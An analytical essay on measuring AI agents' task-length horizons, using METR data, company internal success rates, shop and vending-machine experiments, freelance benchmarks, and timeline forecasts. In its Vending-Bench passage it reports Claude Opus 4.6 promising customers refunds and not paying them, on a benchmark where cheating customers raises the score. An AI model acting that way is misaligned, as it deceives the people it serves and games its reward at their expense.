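In 2025, Toby Ord proposed a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task's human time. If its 50% horizon is h, it completes half of all tasks of length h, a quarter of those of length 2h, and so on:

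p = 2^(−t / h)

Setting p to 0.8 gives t = h × log₂(1 / 0.8), or about 0.32h, so the model predicts that the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. For GPT-5, that would be 44 minutes, but METR's figure is 25 minutes, less than a fifth of the 50% horizon.

A constant failure rate and a logistic curve through GPT-5's two measured horizons also give very different predictions for long tasks:

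| Human time for the task | Success with a constant failure rate | Success on the logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 98% | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 88% | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 9% | 26% |
| 24 hours | 0.07% | 13% |

GPT-5 was less reliable on short tasks than a constant failure rate would suggest. Under the logistic curve, it also has a reasonable chance of finishing some long ones.

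Ord's model could still be right about what happens within each task. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and 10 hours on the other half, and its failure rate is constant within each group. Across both groups, its 50% horizon is about 97 minutes and its 80% horizon is about 20 minutes, a fifth as long. On 97-minute tasks, it completes almost 90% of those in the group it is good at and about 11% of the others.

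In METR's data, agents evidently find some tasks of a given length easy and others nearly impossible. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if every run were independent and the chance of success depended only on how long the task takes a human, the agent would always succeed or always fail in about 60% of the sets of repeated runs. In the actual data, this happened in 83% of them.

We therefore can't tell from the curve alone how an agent's chance of failure changes during a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) adds that nobody knows whether long tasks begin like short ones. If an agent spends most of the first hour of a ten-hour task planning, its results on one-hour tasks may be a poor guide to how it will perform in that hour.

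The choice of curve makes little difference to how models rank. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both kinds of curve to models' results on mathematical programming problems. The two kinds gave similar rankings and horizons of the same order of magnitude.

The choice of method matters much more for high reliability. An agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of nearly 9 hours with a constant failure rate, or about 5 hours if the ratio between its horizons is the same as GPT-5's. At 99%, the two methods give about 24 minutes and 6 minutes. These figures are rough, and newer models may have differently shaped curves. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and faulty tasks would distort the result. If one task in a hundred had a broken scoring program, even a perfect agent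 would reach only 99%.

METR has found that 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates. If GPT-5's ratio of about 5.5 to 1 between the two also holds for later models, horizons must double about 2.5 times between the first model that completes tasks of a given length half the time and the first that completes them 80% of the time. At the current pace, that takes about nine months.

### How far to trust the measurements

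METR assumes that the difficulty of a task for a model rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take to do it. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and refitted the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks. They found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both appear as a tenfold rise on METR's graph.

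Their method predicted success on tasks left out of the fit better than METR's did. It substantially changed the estimated horizons of models in the 2 to 15 minute range, in some cases moving them outside METR's original confidence intervals. Frontier models crossed the flat stretch between GPT-4 in 2023 and the models of early 2025, so a trend fitted to that period may overstate how much they improved. But the flat stretch can't explain the rise from 1 hour to 27 hours, which took place above it.

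Nguyen and Fithian also calculated each model's ability on a scale that doesn't use human time. When they rescaled these abilities to fit on METR's graph, the results were almost identical to METR's numbers. This makes me more confident that METR has measured steady improvement on its tasks than that its horizons are correct in hours and minutes.

In *How to game the METR plot* (2025), the forum user shash42 argued that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from the logistic curve. The argument is partly right. If a benchmark has as many tasks between one and two hours long as between two and four, a model has to solve about the same number of extra tasks each time its horizon doubles. A steady rise in the number of solved tasks then produces exponential growth in the horizon. But the formula doesn't determine how quickly new models solve those tasks. Nguyen and Fithian note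 that the fit doesn't use release dates, and they don't dispute the exponential growth.

The human completion times are another source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in these times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

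Such an error doesn't change the doubling time because it affects all models equally. If every task takes twice as long as METR estimates, a rise from 1 hour to 4 hours becomes a rise from 2 hours to 8, which is still two doublings.

METR also leaves out failed human attempts. If two engineers finish a task in three hours and two others give up, METR records three hours, as it would if all four had finished, although a task that half of them fail is probably harder. Counting the failures raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%, so leaving them out may make METR's figures too low.

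ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to better engineers, which would bias the doubling time. If the people who attempted METR's eight-hour tasks were twice as fast as those who attempted its ten-minute tasks, the eight-hour tasks would take the second group 16 hours. Progress from the ten-minute tasks to the eight-hour tasks would then represent 6.6 doublings instead of 5.6 in the same time, so the true doubling time would be about 15% shorter.

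The data are weakest for long tasks. In version 1.1, METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but had timed people on only five of them. The reason is largely cost. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and easily cost more than a million dollars. Doing the same with 2,000-hour tasks would take 200,000 hours and, at that rate, cost more than $60 million. It would also take at least a year, by which time the models being compared with people would be out of date. Measurements of horizons of months or years will therefore probably depend almost entirely on estimates of how long people would take.

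The tasks are also tidier than most work. In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objected that they are scored automatically and don't involve other agents. METR accepts much of this. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it with a program. These limits matter more for conclusions about jobs than for comparisons between models, because a newer model that does better on tidy tasks will often do better on messy ones too, even if by less.

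### Extending the trend to a year of work

A working year is about 2,000 hours. Starting from 27 hours, a horizon of that length is log₂(2,000 / 27), or about 6.2, doublings away. The time this takes depends on which of METR's growth rates continues:

| Human time for the task | Doublings from 27 hours | At 3.6 months each | At 4.3 months each | At 6.5 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours) | 0.6 | 2 months | 2 months | 4 months |
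| Working month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9 months | 11 months | 17 months |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 months | 27 months | 40 months |

Counting from November 2026, the 50% horizon would reach one working year in about October 2028 at the latest estimated rate, February 2029 at version 1.1's rate since 2023, and April 2030 at the long-run rate since 2019. If the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is the same as GPT-5's, the 80% horizon would reach one working year in mid-2029 at the fastest of these rates and mid-2031 at the slowest.

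The forecast dates depend more on the growth rate than on the starting horizon. If the true horizon is 2.3 times longer or shorter than 27 hours, the dates shift by 1.2 doubling times, which is about four months at the fastest rate and eight at the slowest. Switching between those two rates shifts the date when the horizon reaches one working year by 18 months.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) makes a similar extrapolation in a study of the software business. It leaves out models with horizons above 16 hours, where METR's older measurements are unreliable, and recalculates the trend 10,000 times with different samples of models. The resulting range of dates reflects uncertainty about the choice of models but not about METR's choice of tasks, which changed the doubling time by a fifth in January 2026. The paper warns against reading these dates as a forecast of when agents will replace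 software products.

All these dates depend on the trend continuing for several more doublings. Growth could slow if recent progress depended on rapid increases in RL compute that developers can't afford to repeat. It could also speed up if AI systems do more of the research, which METR believes is already happening at Anthropic.

They also assume that year-long tasks are harder than day-long tasks in the same way that day-long tasks are harder than hour-long ones. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect this, since the relation between human time and difficulty may flatten again or steepen. If it flattens, horizons could jump from weeks to months with little improvement in the models, and if it steepens, the trend could stall even while the models keep improving.

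There are reasons to expect either. A person working on a year-long project spends much of the time on things an agent does quickly, such as reading documentation and writing routine code, and these don't get harder when there are more of them. But the project also requires remembering why earlier decisions were made and noticing when new results have undermined them, which agents still have trouble with in long sessions. In the experiment by Froger and colleagues, a larger context window made the leading models worse at a series of coding tasks, and a year of work would involve a far longer history.

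The extrapolation also applies only to work that can be scored, because the 27-hour figure comes from such work. An agent that can complete year-long programming projects wouldn't necessarily be able to run a department for a year. The department's state would persist, and other people would react to the agent's decisions, often before anyone knew whether those decisions were good.

### Dividing a long project

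A long project isn't always a long task in METR's sense. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people or agents could do them in parallel. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that only makes sense to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

Much commercial work lies between the two. Suppose an agent can divide a 2,000-hour software project into 100 pieces of 20 hours, and completes each piece half the time. If it can't tell which pieces have failed, the whole project will work about once in 10³⁰ attempts. If each piece has a reliable test, the agent can retry the pieces that fail. With up to ten independent attempts per piece, it would finish all 100 about 91% of the time, even though its horizon is far below 2,000 hours.

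But real attempts aren't independent. If the pieces were like the tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the agent would fail about 33 of them however often it tried, and would have to divide those further or ask a person for help. Retrying would work well for another third, on which its results would vary between attempts.

Someone also has to divide the project into pieces that agents can work on separately. Bad divisions produce 100 pieces that pass their own tests but don't fit together. This kind of planning is hard to score until the project is nearly finished, so it is probably more like METR's judgement tasks than its coding tasks. Agents could complete some year-long software projects well before their measured horizon reaches a year if people supply the plan and the tests. If agents must supply both, their judgement may hold them back for longer than the coding trend suggests.

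## What agents achieve in actual work

Actual work is messier than METR's tests. People give agents whatever needs doing, sometimes in one vague sentence, and may not find out for weeks whether the result was any good. Agents do worse under these conditions. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents, working without human help, completed slightly less than half of the two- to four-hour research tasks that staff gave them. The best models in METR's tests succeeded about as often on tasks roughly ten times as long.

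### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company measured its agents' success. An AI agent classified researchers' sessions and looked for evidence that each task had succeeded or failed. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain, this method gives a success rate of 50%, although the true rate could be from 40% to 60%.

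Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people often had to help. Over the last six months of data, someone intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The overall success rate for tasks of that length was therefore more than twice the rate at which agents succeeded alone.

OpenAI published a second report in November, using a revised method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these rates of success without human intervention:

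| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's formula can turn these rates into rough horizons. If each group of tasks sits at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours), the two rates for each month determine a logistic curve:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
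| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this estimate, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, somewhat slower than in METR's tests. The 80% horizon barely moved because the odds of success rose more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the curve of success against task length. The 80% figures are unreliable, however, because they apply to tasks much shorter than those used in the calculation.

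OpenAI also warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign to agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers 2* (2026) notes that better choices about what to delegate could explain part of the improvement.

Success varied widely between kinds of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded alone 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users. A checkable result evidently isn't enough for agents to succeed reliably. Serving code should suit outcome training fairly well, because a program can test it for speed and correct output. Monitoring is probably more repetitive, while serving code has to fit in with many other systems.

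Researchers mostly delegate execution to agents. OpenAI sorted its agents' output into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Output grew in every phase between January and August, but high-level planning remained a tiny share of the total. Staff interviewed for the November report complained about agents' research judgement and about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas OpenAI had sampled from those behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped generate key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their edge in ideas would last.

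In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Given the success rates on tasks of four to eight hours, its success depends heavily on that direction.

Some of the best evidence that agents are useful comes from how often researchers ask colleagues for help. Posts to one of OpenAI's main internal channels for technical support fell during 2026, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel to which those questions had moved. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers would probably have kept coming if the agents' fixes hadn't worked.

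Researchers also say they value the agents highly. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would trade 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents, though the question was hypothetical.

### Benchmark horizons and internal ones

Google has also released data on its own staff's use of agents. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and finds that agents were automating some components while people remained involved.

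The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam used both companies' data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do at work. He had already explained his scepticism about AI systems rapidly improving themselves in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), he compared the companies' internal 80% horizons with benchmark horizons for the same models, which he estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines the results of many benchmarks. The estimated benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

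Naam also estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. The internal horizons must therefore have been about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. OpenAI's 12 minutes is close to the 16 minutes calculated above from its success rates. A researcher who wanted an agent to succeed alone 80% of the time would have to limit it to tasks of about 15 minutes.

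The 26.7 hours looks much too long for Naam's comparison with 80% horizons. METR's figure in November was 27 hours at 50% success, or roughly 5 to 9 hours at 80%. The 80% figure would be 25 to 45 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Naam's ratio of 33 for OpenAI's own models falls within this range, so it is a more believable estimate of the gap than 133.

The gap is also smaller at 50% success. METR's 27 hours is about 12 times the 2 hours 13 minutes estimated from OpenAI's rates.

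### Why the horizons differ

Naam discusses the objection that some tasks at work are impossible. An agent can't finish a task if it lacks access to a file it needs, or if the researcher's idea doesn't work. People have completed most of METR's tasks.

Even a few impossible tasks can shorten an 80% horizon a great deal. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, so the tasks have to be much shorter. For an agent whose success falls with task length as steeply as GPT-5's did in METR's tests, the effect would be:

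| Share of tasks that are impossible | Success needed on the rest | 80% horizon becomes shorter by a factor of | Naam's ratio of 33 without this effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1 | 33 |
| 5% | 84% | 1.4 | 23 |
| 10% | 89% | 2.3 | 14 |
| 15% | 94% | 5.5 | 6 |

If 20% of tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete all the rest to reach an 80% success rate. The true share of impossible tasks is hard to guess, but 10% wouldn't be surprising in research. The 50% horizon is much less sensitive to impossible tasks. If 15% of tasks were impossible, it would shrink by a factor of about 1.5.

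Human time may also mean different things in the two measurements. METR times newcomers to a project, whereas OpenAI's estimates may be for researchers who know the code well and so need much less time for the same task. In their 2025 paper on time horizons, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to resolve issues in METR's own code. A fivefold difference would reduce the gap at 50% success from a factor of 12 to a factor of less than 3.

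People may also give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. Suppose an agent's success rate rises from 60% to 70% on routine tasks and from 20% to 30% on ambitious ones. If researchers respond by raising the share of ambitious tasks from 20% to 50%, the overall success rate falls from 52% to 50%. Such a shift could explain part of Naam's finding that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark trends predicted. It explains less of the gap in any one month. Researchers also avoid giving agents tasks they expect them to fail, which makes internal horizons look longer than they would if agents had to do all of a researcher's work.

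Another possibility is that Anthropic is well ahead of both companies. Anthropic hasn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's, so Naam mostly left it out of the comparison. The Rundown AI reported that, by Anthropic's own index, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The index can't be converted into a horizon, and it relies partly on Claude's ratings.

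Impossible tasks and different ways of counting human time could together account for most of the gap that Naam found. That would make METR's measurements more credible, but it wouldn't help an employer much, because vague requests and missing permissions are part of the job, and the people whose work the agent would take over already know the code. The internal figures are a better guide for deciding how long to leave an agent alone.

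### Running a shop for weeks

OpenAI's success rates cover jobs that take up to a day, but running a business takes months, and a bad decision in the first week affects all the later ones.

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month (*Project Vend*, 2025). Claude chose the products, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack, while people restocked the fridge. The shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, and didn't take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sold online for $15.

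Claude also had trouble acting on what it had learned. An employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff. Claude agreed and announced that it would end discounts, but offered them again within days.

Later in 2025, Anthropic gave newer models better tools and opened shops in New York and London. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic gave much of the credit to fixed procedures, such as making the agent check prices and delivery times before promising anything to a customer. Adding a second agent as chief executive helped less, because it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. That December, the *Wall Street Journal* also let an agent run a vending machine in its newsroom. Reporters talked the agent into giving away its stock, and it ended up more than $1,000 in the red.

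The improved shops show that a company can get decent results from an agent by restricting what it does. They are weaker evidence that agents learn to run a business, because people worked out most of the lessons and built them into the tools.

Andon Labs also built a simulated version, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025). An agent starts with $500, orders stock by email and pays a daily fee for its machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it. But every model had runs that went badly wrong. An agent might assume that a delivery had arrived early, find nothing to sell, and never recover. These breakdowns didn't coincide with the agent's context filling up, so running out of memory probably wasn't the main cause.

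The second version lasts a simulated year and includes suppliers who overcharge or go out of business. Gemini 3 Pro averaged about $5,500 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would earn around $63,000, about eight times what Opus made. Opus also promised refunds to customers and then didn't pay them. The benchmark scores only the final bank balance and doesn't simulate customers who sue, so cheating customers can raise an agent's score.

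Developers have released much stronger models since February, and the gap between the models' results and those of a good strategy has probably narrowed. The simulated year also leaves out staff who argue for discounts, and they caused much of the trouble in the real shops.

### Paid freelance projects

The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues, tests agents on work that clients had already paid people to do. It contains 240 projects from freelance marketplaces, including animation, architecture, video games, product design and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Agents received the same brief and files as the freelancer. People then judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

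In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. These were worth $1,720 of the roughly $144,000 total, or 1.2%, so it mostly succeeded on the cheaper ones. Claude Opus 4.5 later raised the top success rate to 3.75%.

These rates are far below what software benchmarks would suggest. GPT-5 passed on 1.7% of the freelance projects, whereas the logistic curve from METR's tests implies about a 21% chance of success on a software task of 11.5 hours, the median project length. The comparison is crude because the projects vary in length. Still, a twelvefold difference suggests that the trend in coding was a poor guide to freelance work in general.

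Many failures were basic. Agents delivered corrupted files, videos that were far too short, or drawings in which a house changed shape from one view to the next. A freelancer would notice such mistakes by looking at the result, but agents in 2025 had trouble seeing whether a 3D model or an animation looked right. Their scores on computer use have risen a lot since then. In the work tested, agents did best at audio editing, image generation, report writing and simple data visualisation, where models could produce much of the work directly or write code for it.

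The scores are old by late-2026 standards. Repeating the evaluation with current models would be one of the better tests of whether skill has carried over from coding to other professions, because the projects cover many fields and people judge the finished work. But the index leaves out some of the difficulty of freelancing, since an agent doesn't have to find clients, ask them what they meant or adapt when they change their minds.

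### Robots on a production line

According to Google DeepMind's announcement of *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026), a humanoid robot running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines in a trial, with a 96% success rate. Google DeepMind presented the trial as a proof of concept, so it doesn't show that the robot could replace a worker for months at a time.

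A 96% success rate would be excellent for a research assistant but is inconvenient on a production line. A robot that handles 500 parts in a shift and succeeds on 96% of them will fail about 20 times, and someone has to be nearby to deal with the failures. At 99%, it will fail about five times. Whether the robot saves any labour depends on how quickly it recovers by itself and how many robots one person can look after.

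Other robots have reached higher success rates at narrower jobs. In July, the newsletter Import AI (2026) described a system that folded nine types of garment with a success rate of 99.1%, which amounted to 778 successful folds and about seven failures. Its developers found that the remaining failures were difficult cases that appeared only when the robot ran repeatedly in the real world. They collected examples of the robot recovering from mistakes and trained it further on them.

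This is learning from results in a real environment, and it works for folding because the job repeats. Another shirt or car part arrives without anyone having to reset the environment, so a production line offers some of the repeatable practice that a lawsuit or a sales negotiation doesn't. Failures are also usually easy to see and do little damage. Factories may therefore be easier places for agents to learn than many offices.

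Robots can also practise partly in simulation. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) describes how Google's general-purpose model learned to put soda cans in a pedal bin using a four-legged Spot robot with an arm. The model first built a simulated copy of the bin and practised on it. This is a small, working example of the self-made practice that Patel calls dreaming. However, a bin follows simple physical laws, and the model could check its copy against the real one in a few seconds.

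### More activity than results

Agents can run for a long time without achieving much, so usage is a risky measure of their performance. In August, OpenAI's research organisation ran 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and by October the average was 5.7 per researcher. These figures measure running time and, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, include agents working in parallel and subagents started by other agents, so five agents that each spent a day failing at the same task would count as five workdays.

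Output closer to the goal of research, such as experiments, has grown more slowly than the use of agents or the amount of code. According to *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a forum user's review of the charts in OpenAI's November report, researchers' use of coding agents had risen by about 900% since July and lines of code changed per contributor had risen about eightfold, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. Experiments need chips as well as code, so a shortage of computing power could explain this even if the agents' code was good. Researchers might also be running better experiments, which a count wouldn't measure.

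OpenAI's engineers provide a more detailed example. They have Codex agents investigate changes that make ChatGPT slower. Rupture Brief Tech's *OpenAI Says Its Codex Agents Found the Cause of More Than 600* (2026) gives the approximate figures for just over three months:

| Stage | Number | Share of investigations |
|---|---|---|
| Investigations by agents | 1,700 | 100% |
| Agents found the cause | 600 | 35% |
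| Agents proposed a fix | 400 | 24% |
| Shipped fixes that agents influenced or matched | 50 | 3% |
| Fixes shipped exactly as an agent wrote them | 15 | 0.9% |

The agents handled 17 investigations a day but produced only about one finished fix a week, so their measured output depends on the stage being counted. The second figure understates their usefulness, because finding the cause is often the hardest part of fixing a slow system, and an engineer who rewrites the agent's solution still benefits from the diagnosis. Some proposed fixes may also have been correct but not worth the effort. But the agents were working on a live service used by a very large number of people, and engineers still made nearly all the decisions at that point.

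Checking takes more time as agents produce more. OpenAI published a set of AI-written mathematical results on 6 October. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Software can catch such errors in formal proofs, but most work has no equivalent, so people have to read the output to check it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output using AI. Pull requests per developer did double, and the share that the firm later reversed didn't rise. This is a real gain if the changes were as useful as before. But the developers knew about the target, and they could easily have met it by splitting one change into two or by making changes that nobody needed. Neither would raise the share of reversals.

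Demirer, Musolff and Yang traced AI's effect beyond writing code, to publishing software and attracting users. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) summarises their results. AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match.

A simple calculation shows how so much more coding can lead to so few more releases. Suppose that coding makes up a share f of the time behind each release, that it becomes 2.8 times as fast, and that everything else takes as long as before. The number of releases then rises by a factor of:

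1 / (1 − f + f / 2.8)

This equals 1.3 when f is about 36%. The other 64% would be work such as deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and talking to users. If that is roughly right, even instant coding would raise releases by only 56%, and raising output much further would require agents to take over some of the remaining work.

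## Dated forecasts and how they have fared

Forecasts of when agents will take over the remaining work differ by more than a decade. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a conversation from late November, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo said AI was slightly more likely than not to automate all of AI research in 2027. Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who helped propose replication training, puts the median date for full automation at 2040, with earlier and later dates equally likely. Part of the gap is real disagreement, and part comes from forecasting different events.

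### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is a detailed scenario of how AI might develop. In the scenario, AI systems go from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, meaning that they become much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Many readers took the scenario as a prediction that superintelligence would arrive in 2027. According to a note added that November, 2027 had been the most likely single year, and the forecasters' medians were somewhat later. For instance, someone who gave 2026 a 5% chance, 2027 20%, 2028 15% and each later year less than 15% would have 2027 as the most likely year but a median of 2029 or later. FutureSearch (2025), a company that worked on the scenario's timelines, had predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters thought.

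In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's first year with actual events. They found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as predicted and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July 2026, newer data had raised the figure to about 75%, at which the transition would run from August 2027 to November 2028.

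That is a good result for a scenario with so many specific numbers. But the predictions for 2025 mostly required existing trends to continue. The events it predicts for 2027 depend on AI speeding up AI research, and the results from 2025 are little evidence of whether it will.

### Steady and accelerating growth

The plain way to extend METR's time horizons is to assume that every doubling takes as long as the last. Kokotajlo and his co-forecasters also consider accelerating growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the next doubling takes D months, and each later one takes a fraction q of the time of its predecessor, then:

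time for n doublings = D × (1 − qⁿ) / (1 − q)

When q is 1, the growth is plain exponential and the time is just n × D. Starting from 27 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the two assumptions give:

| Horizon | Every doubling takes 3.6 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| Working month | 9 months | 9 months |
| Working year | 22 months | 17 months |
| 10 working years | 34 months | 23 months |
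| 100 working years | 46 months | 27 months |
| Any length at all | Never | 36 months |

With accelerating growth, the total can't exceed D / (1 − q), which is 36 months here. At that point, the formula gives an infinite horizon.

An infinite horizon would only mean that agents no longer fail because a task is long. Cotra suggested that if agents could dependably do 80-hour tasks, teams of them might make progress on a project of any size by dividing it up. She thought this probably wouldn't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

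Growth could also accelerate because better AI systems speed up the research behind the next ones. This argument is independent of the first, which is about how task difficulty rises with length.

The two kinds of growth are hard to distinguish by measurement. After two doublings, the curves in the table are only about 11 days apart, far less than the error in any estimated horizon. The longer record shows shrinking doubling times. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put them at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, and METR's latest figure is about 110. This trend fits either accelerating growth or a one-time expansion of RL spending.

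Greenblatt also described an optimistic forecast that had failed. There had been reasonable arguments that larger RL runs would bring eight-hour horizons by August 2025, but GPT-5's horizon that month was a little over two hours. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours the following February, about six months later than forecast.

### The AI Futures Project's revisions

Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, has revised its dates several times since AI 2027. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model had. A large part of the change came from expecting AI to help less with research before coding was fully automated.

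The next revision, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), brought Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one.

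A rough calculation shows how much each change matters. If the ratio between Opus 4.6's horizons was the same as GPT-5's, its 80% horizon was a little over two hours. With plain exponential growth, reaching three working years from there would take about 63 months at the old doubling time and 46 at the new one. Lowering the target to one year cuts the 46 months to 39, which would be spring 2029. Kokotajlo's median was almost a year earlier, and accelerating growth probably accounts for much of that difference.

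Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their dates only slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), but conceded two weaknesses in the method. Nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree strongly about how much horizon growth will accelerate, which can change the date enormously.

They now prefer to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they estimate how fast uplift minus 1 doubles. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI and the excess of 0.5 doubles every six months, the excess reaches 8 after two years, which makes the uplift 9.

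Uplift is closer to what forecasters want to know, but it has become hard to measure. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), some developers declined to join its randomised study, or withheld tasks from it, because they expected AI to speed up the work. The study therefore probably understated the uplift. Companies can ask their engineers instead, but people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

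### Cotra's two forecasts for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest 50% horizon that METR would measure on software tasks by the end of the year. The record was then about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours. She chose a median of 24 hours because growth might have sped up, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

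Seven weeks later, Cotra considered this forecast much too low. METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. METR's test included 19 software tasks that it estimated would take people more than eight hours. Opus solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. Agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months, though both projects had very precise specifications. Cotra raised her guess for the end of the year to over 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it.

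METR's November figure of up to 27 hours neither confirms Cotra's January forecast nor refutes the March one, because both forecasts were for the kind of task in METR's old set and the figure comes from a new set with harder tasks. A model can have a 27-hour horizon on hard tasks and a much longer one on easier tasks that take people just as long.

The growth rate is evidence for the March forecast. If the horizon on the old tasks had doubled every 3.6 months from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, it would be about 94 hours at the end of December. At 4.3 months per doubling, it would be about 67 hours. But the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was so wide that the faster rate gives anything from about 40 to 500 hours.

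METR could compare the two task sets by testing Opus 4.6 on the new tasks. Testing the latest models on the old tasks wouldn't settle the question, because they would solve nearly all of them. If Opus 4.6 had a horizon of six hours on the new tasks, half its old figure, then 27 hours on the new tasks would correspond to roughly 54 on the old ones, which is between her two forecasts. The conversion would be rough, since the two sets may not differ by the same factor at every task length.

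### Forecasts of a decade or more

Not all METR researchers have expected automation within a couple of years. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR published a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, with a median forecast of around 2032 for near-full automation of AI research and development. That is a more demanding event than the automation of coding. The model predates METR's evidence from inside Anthropic, which would probably make the forecast earlier.

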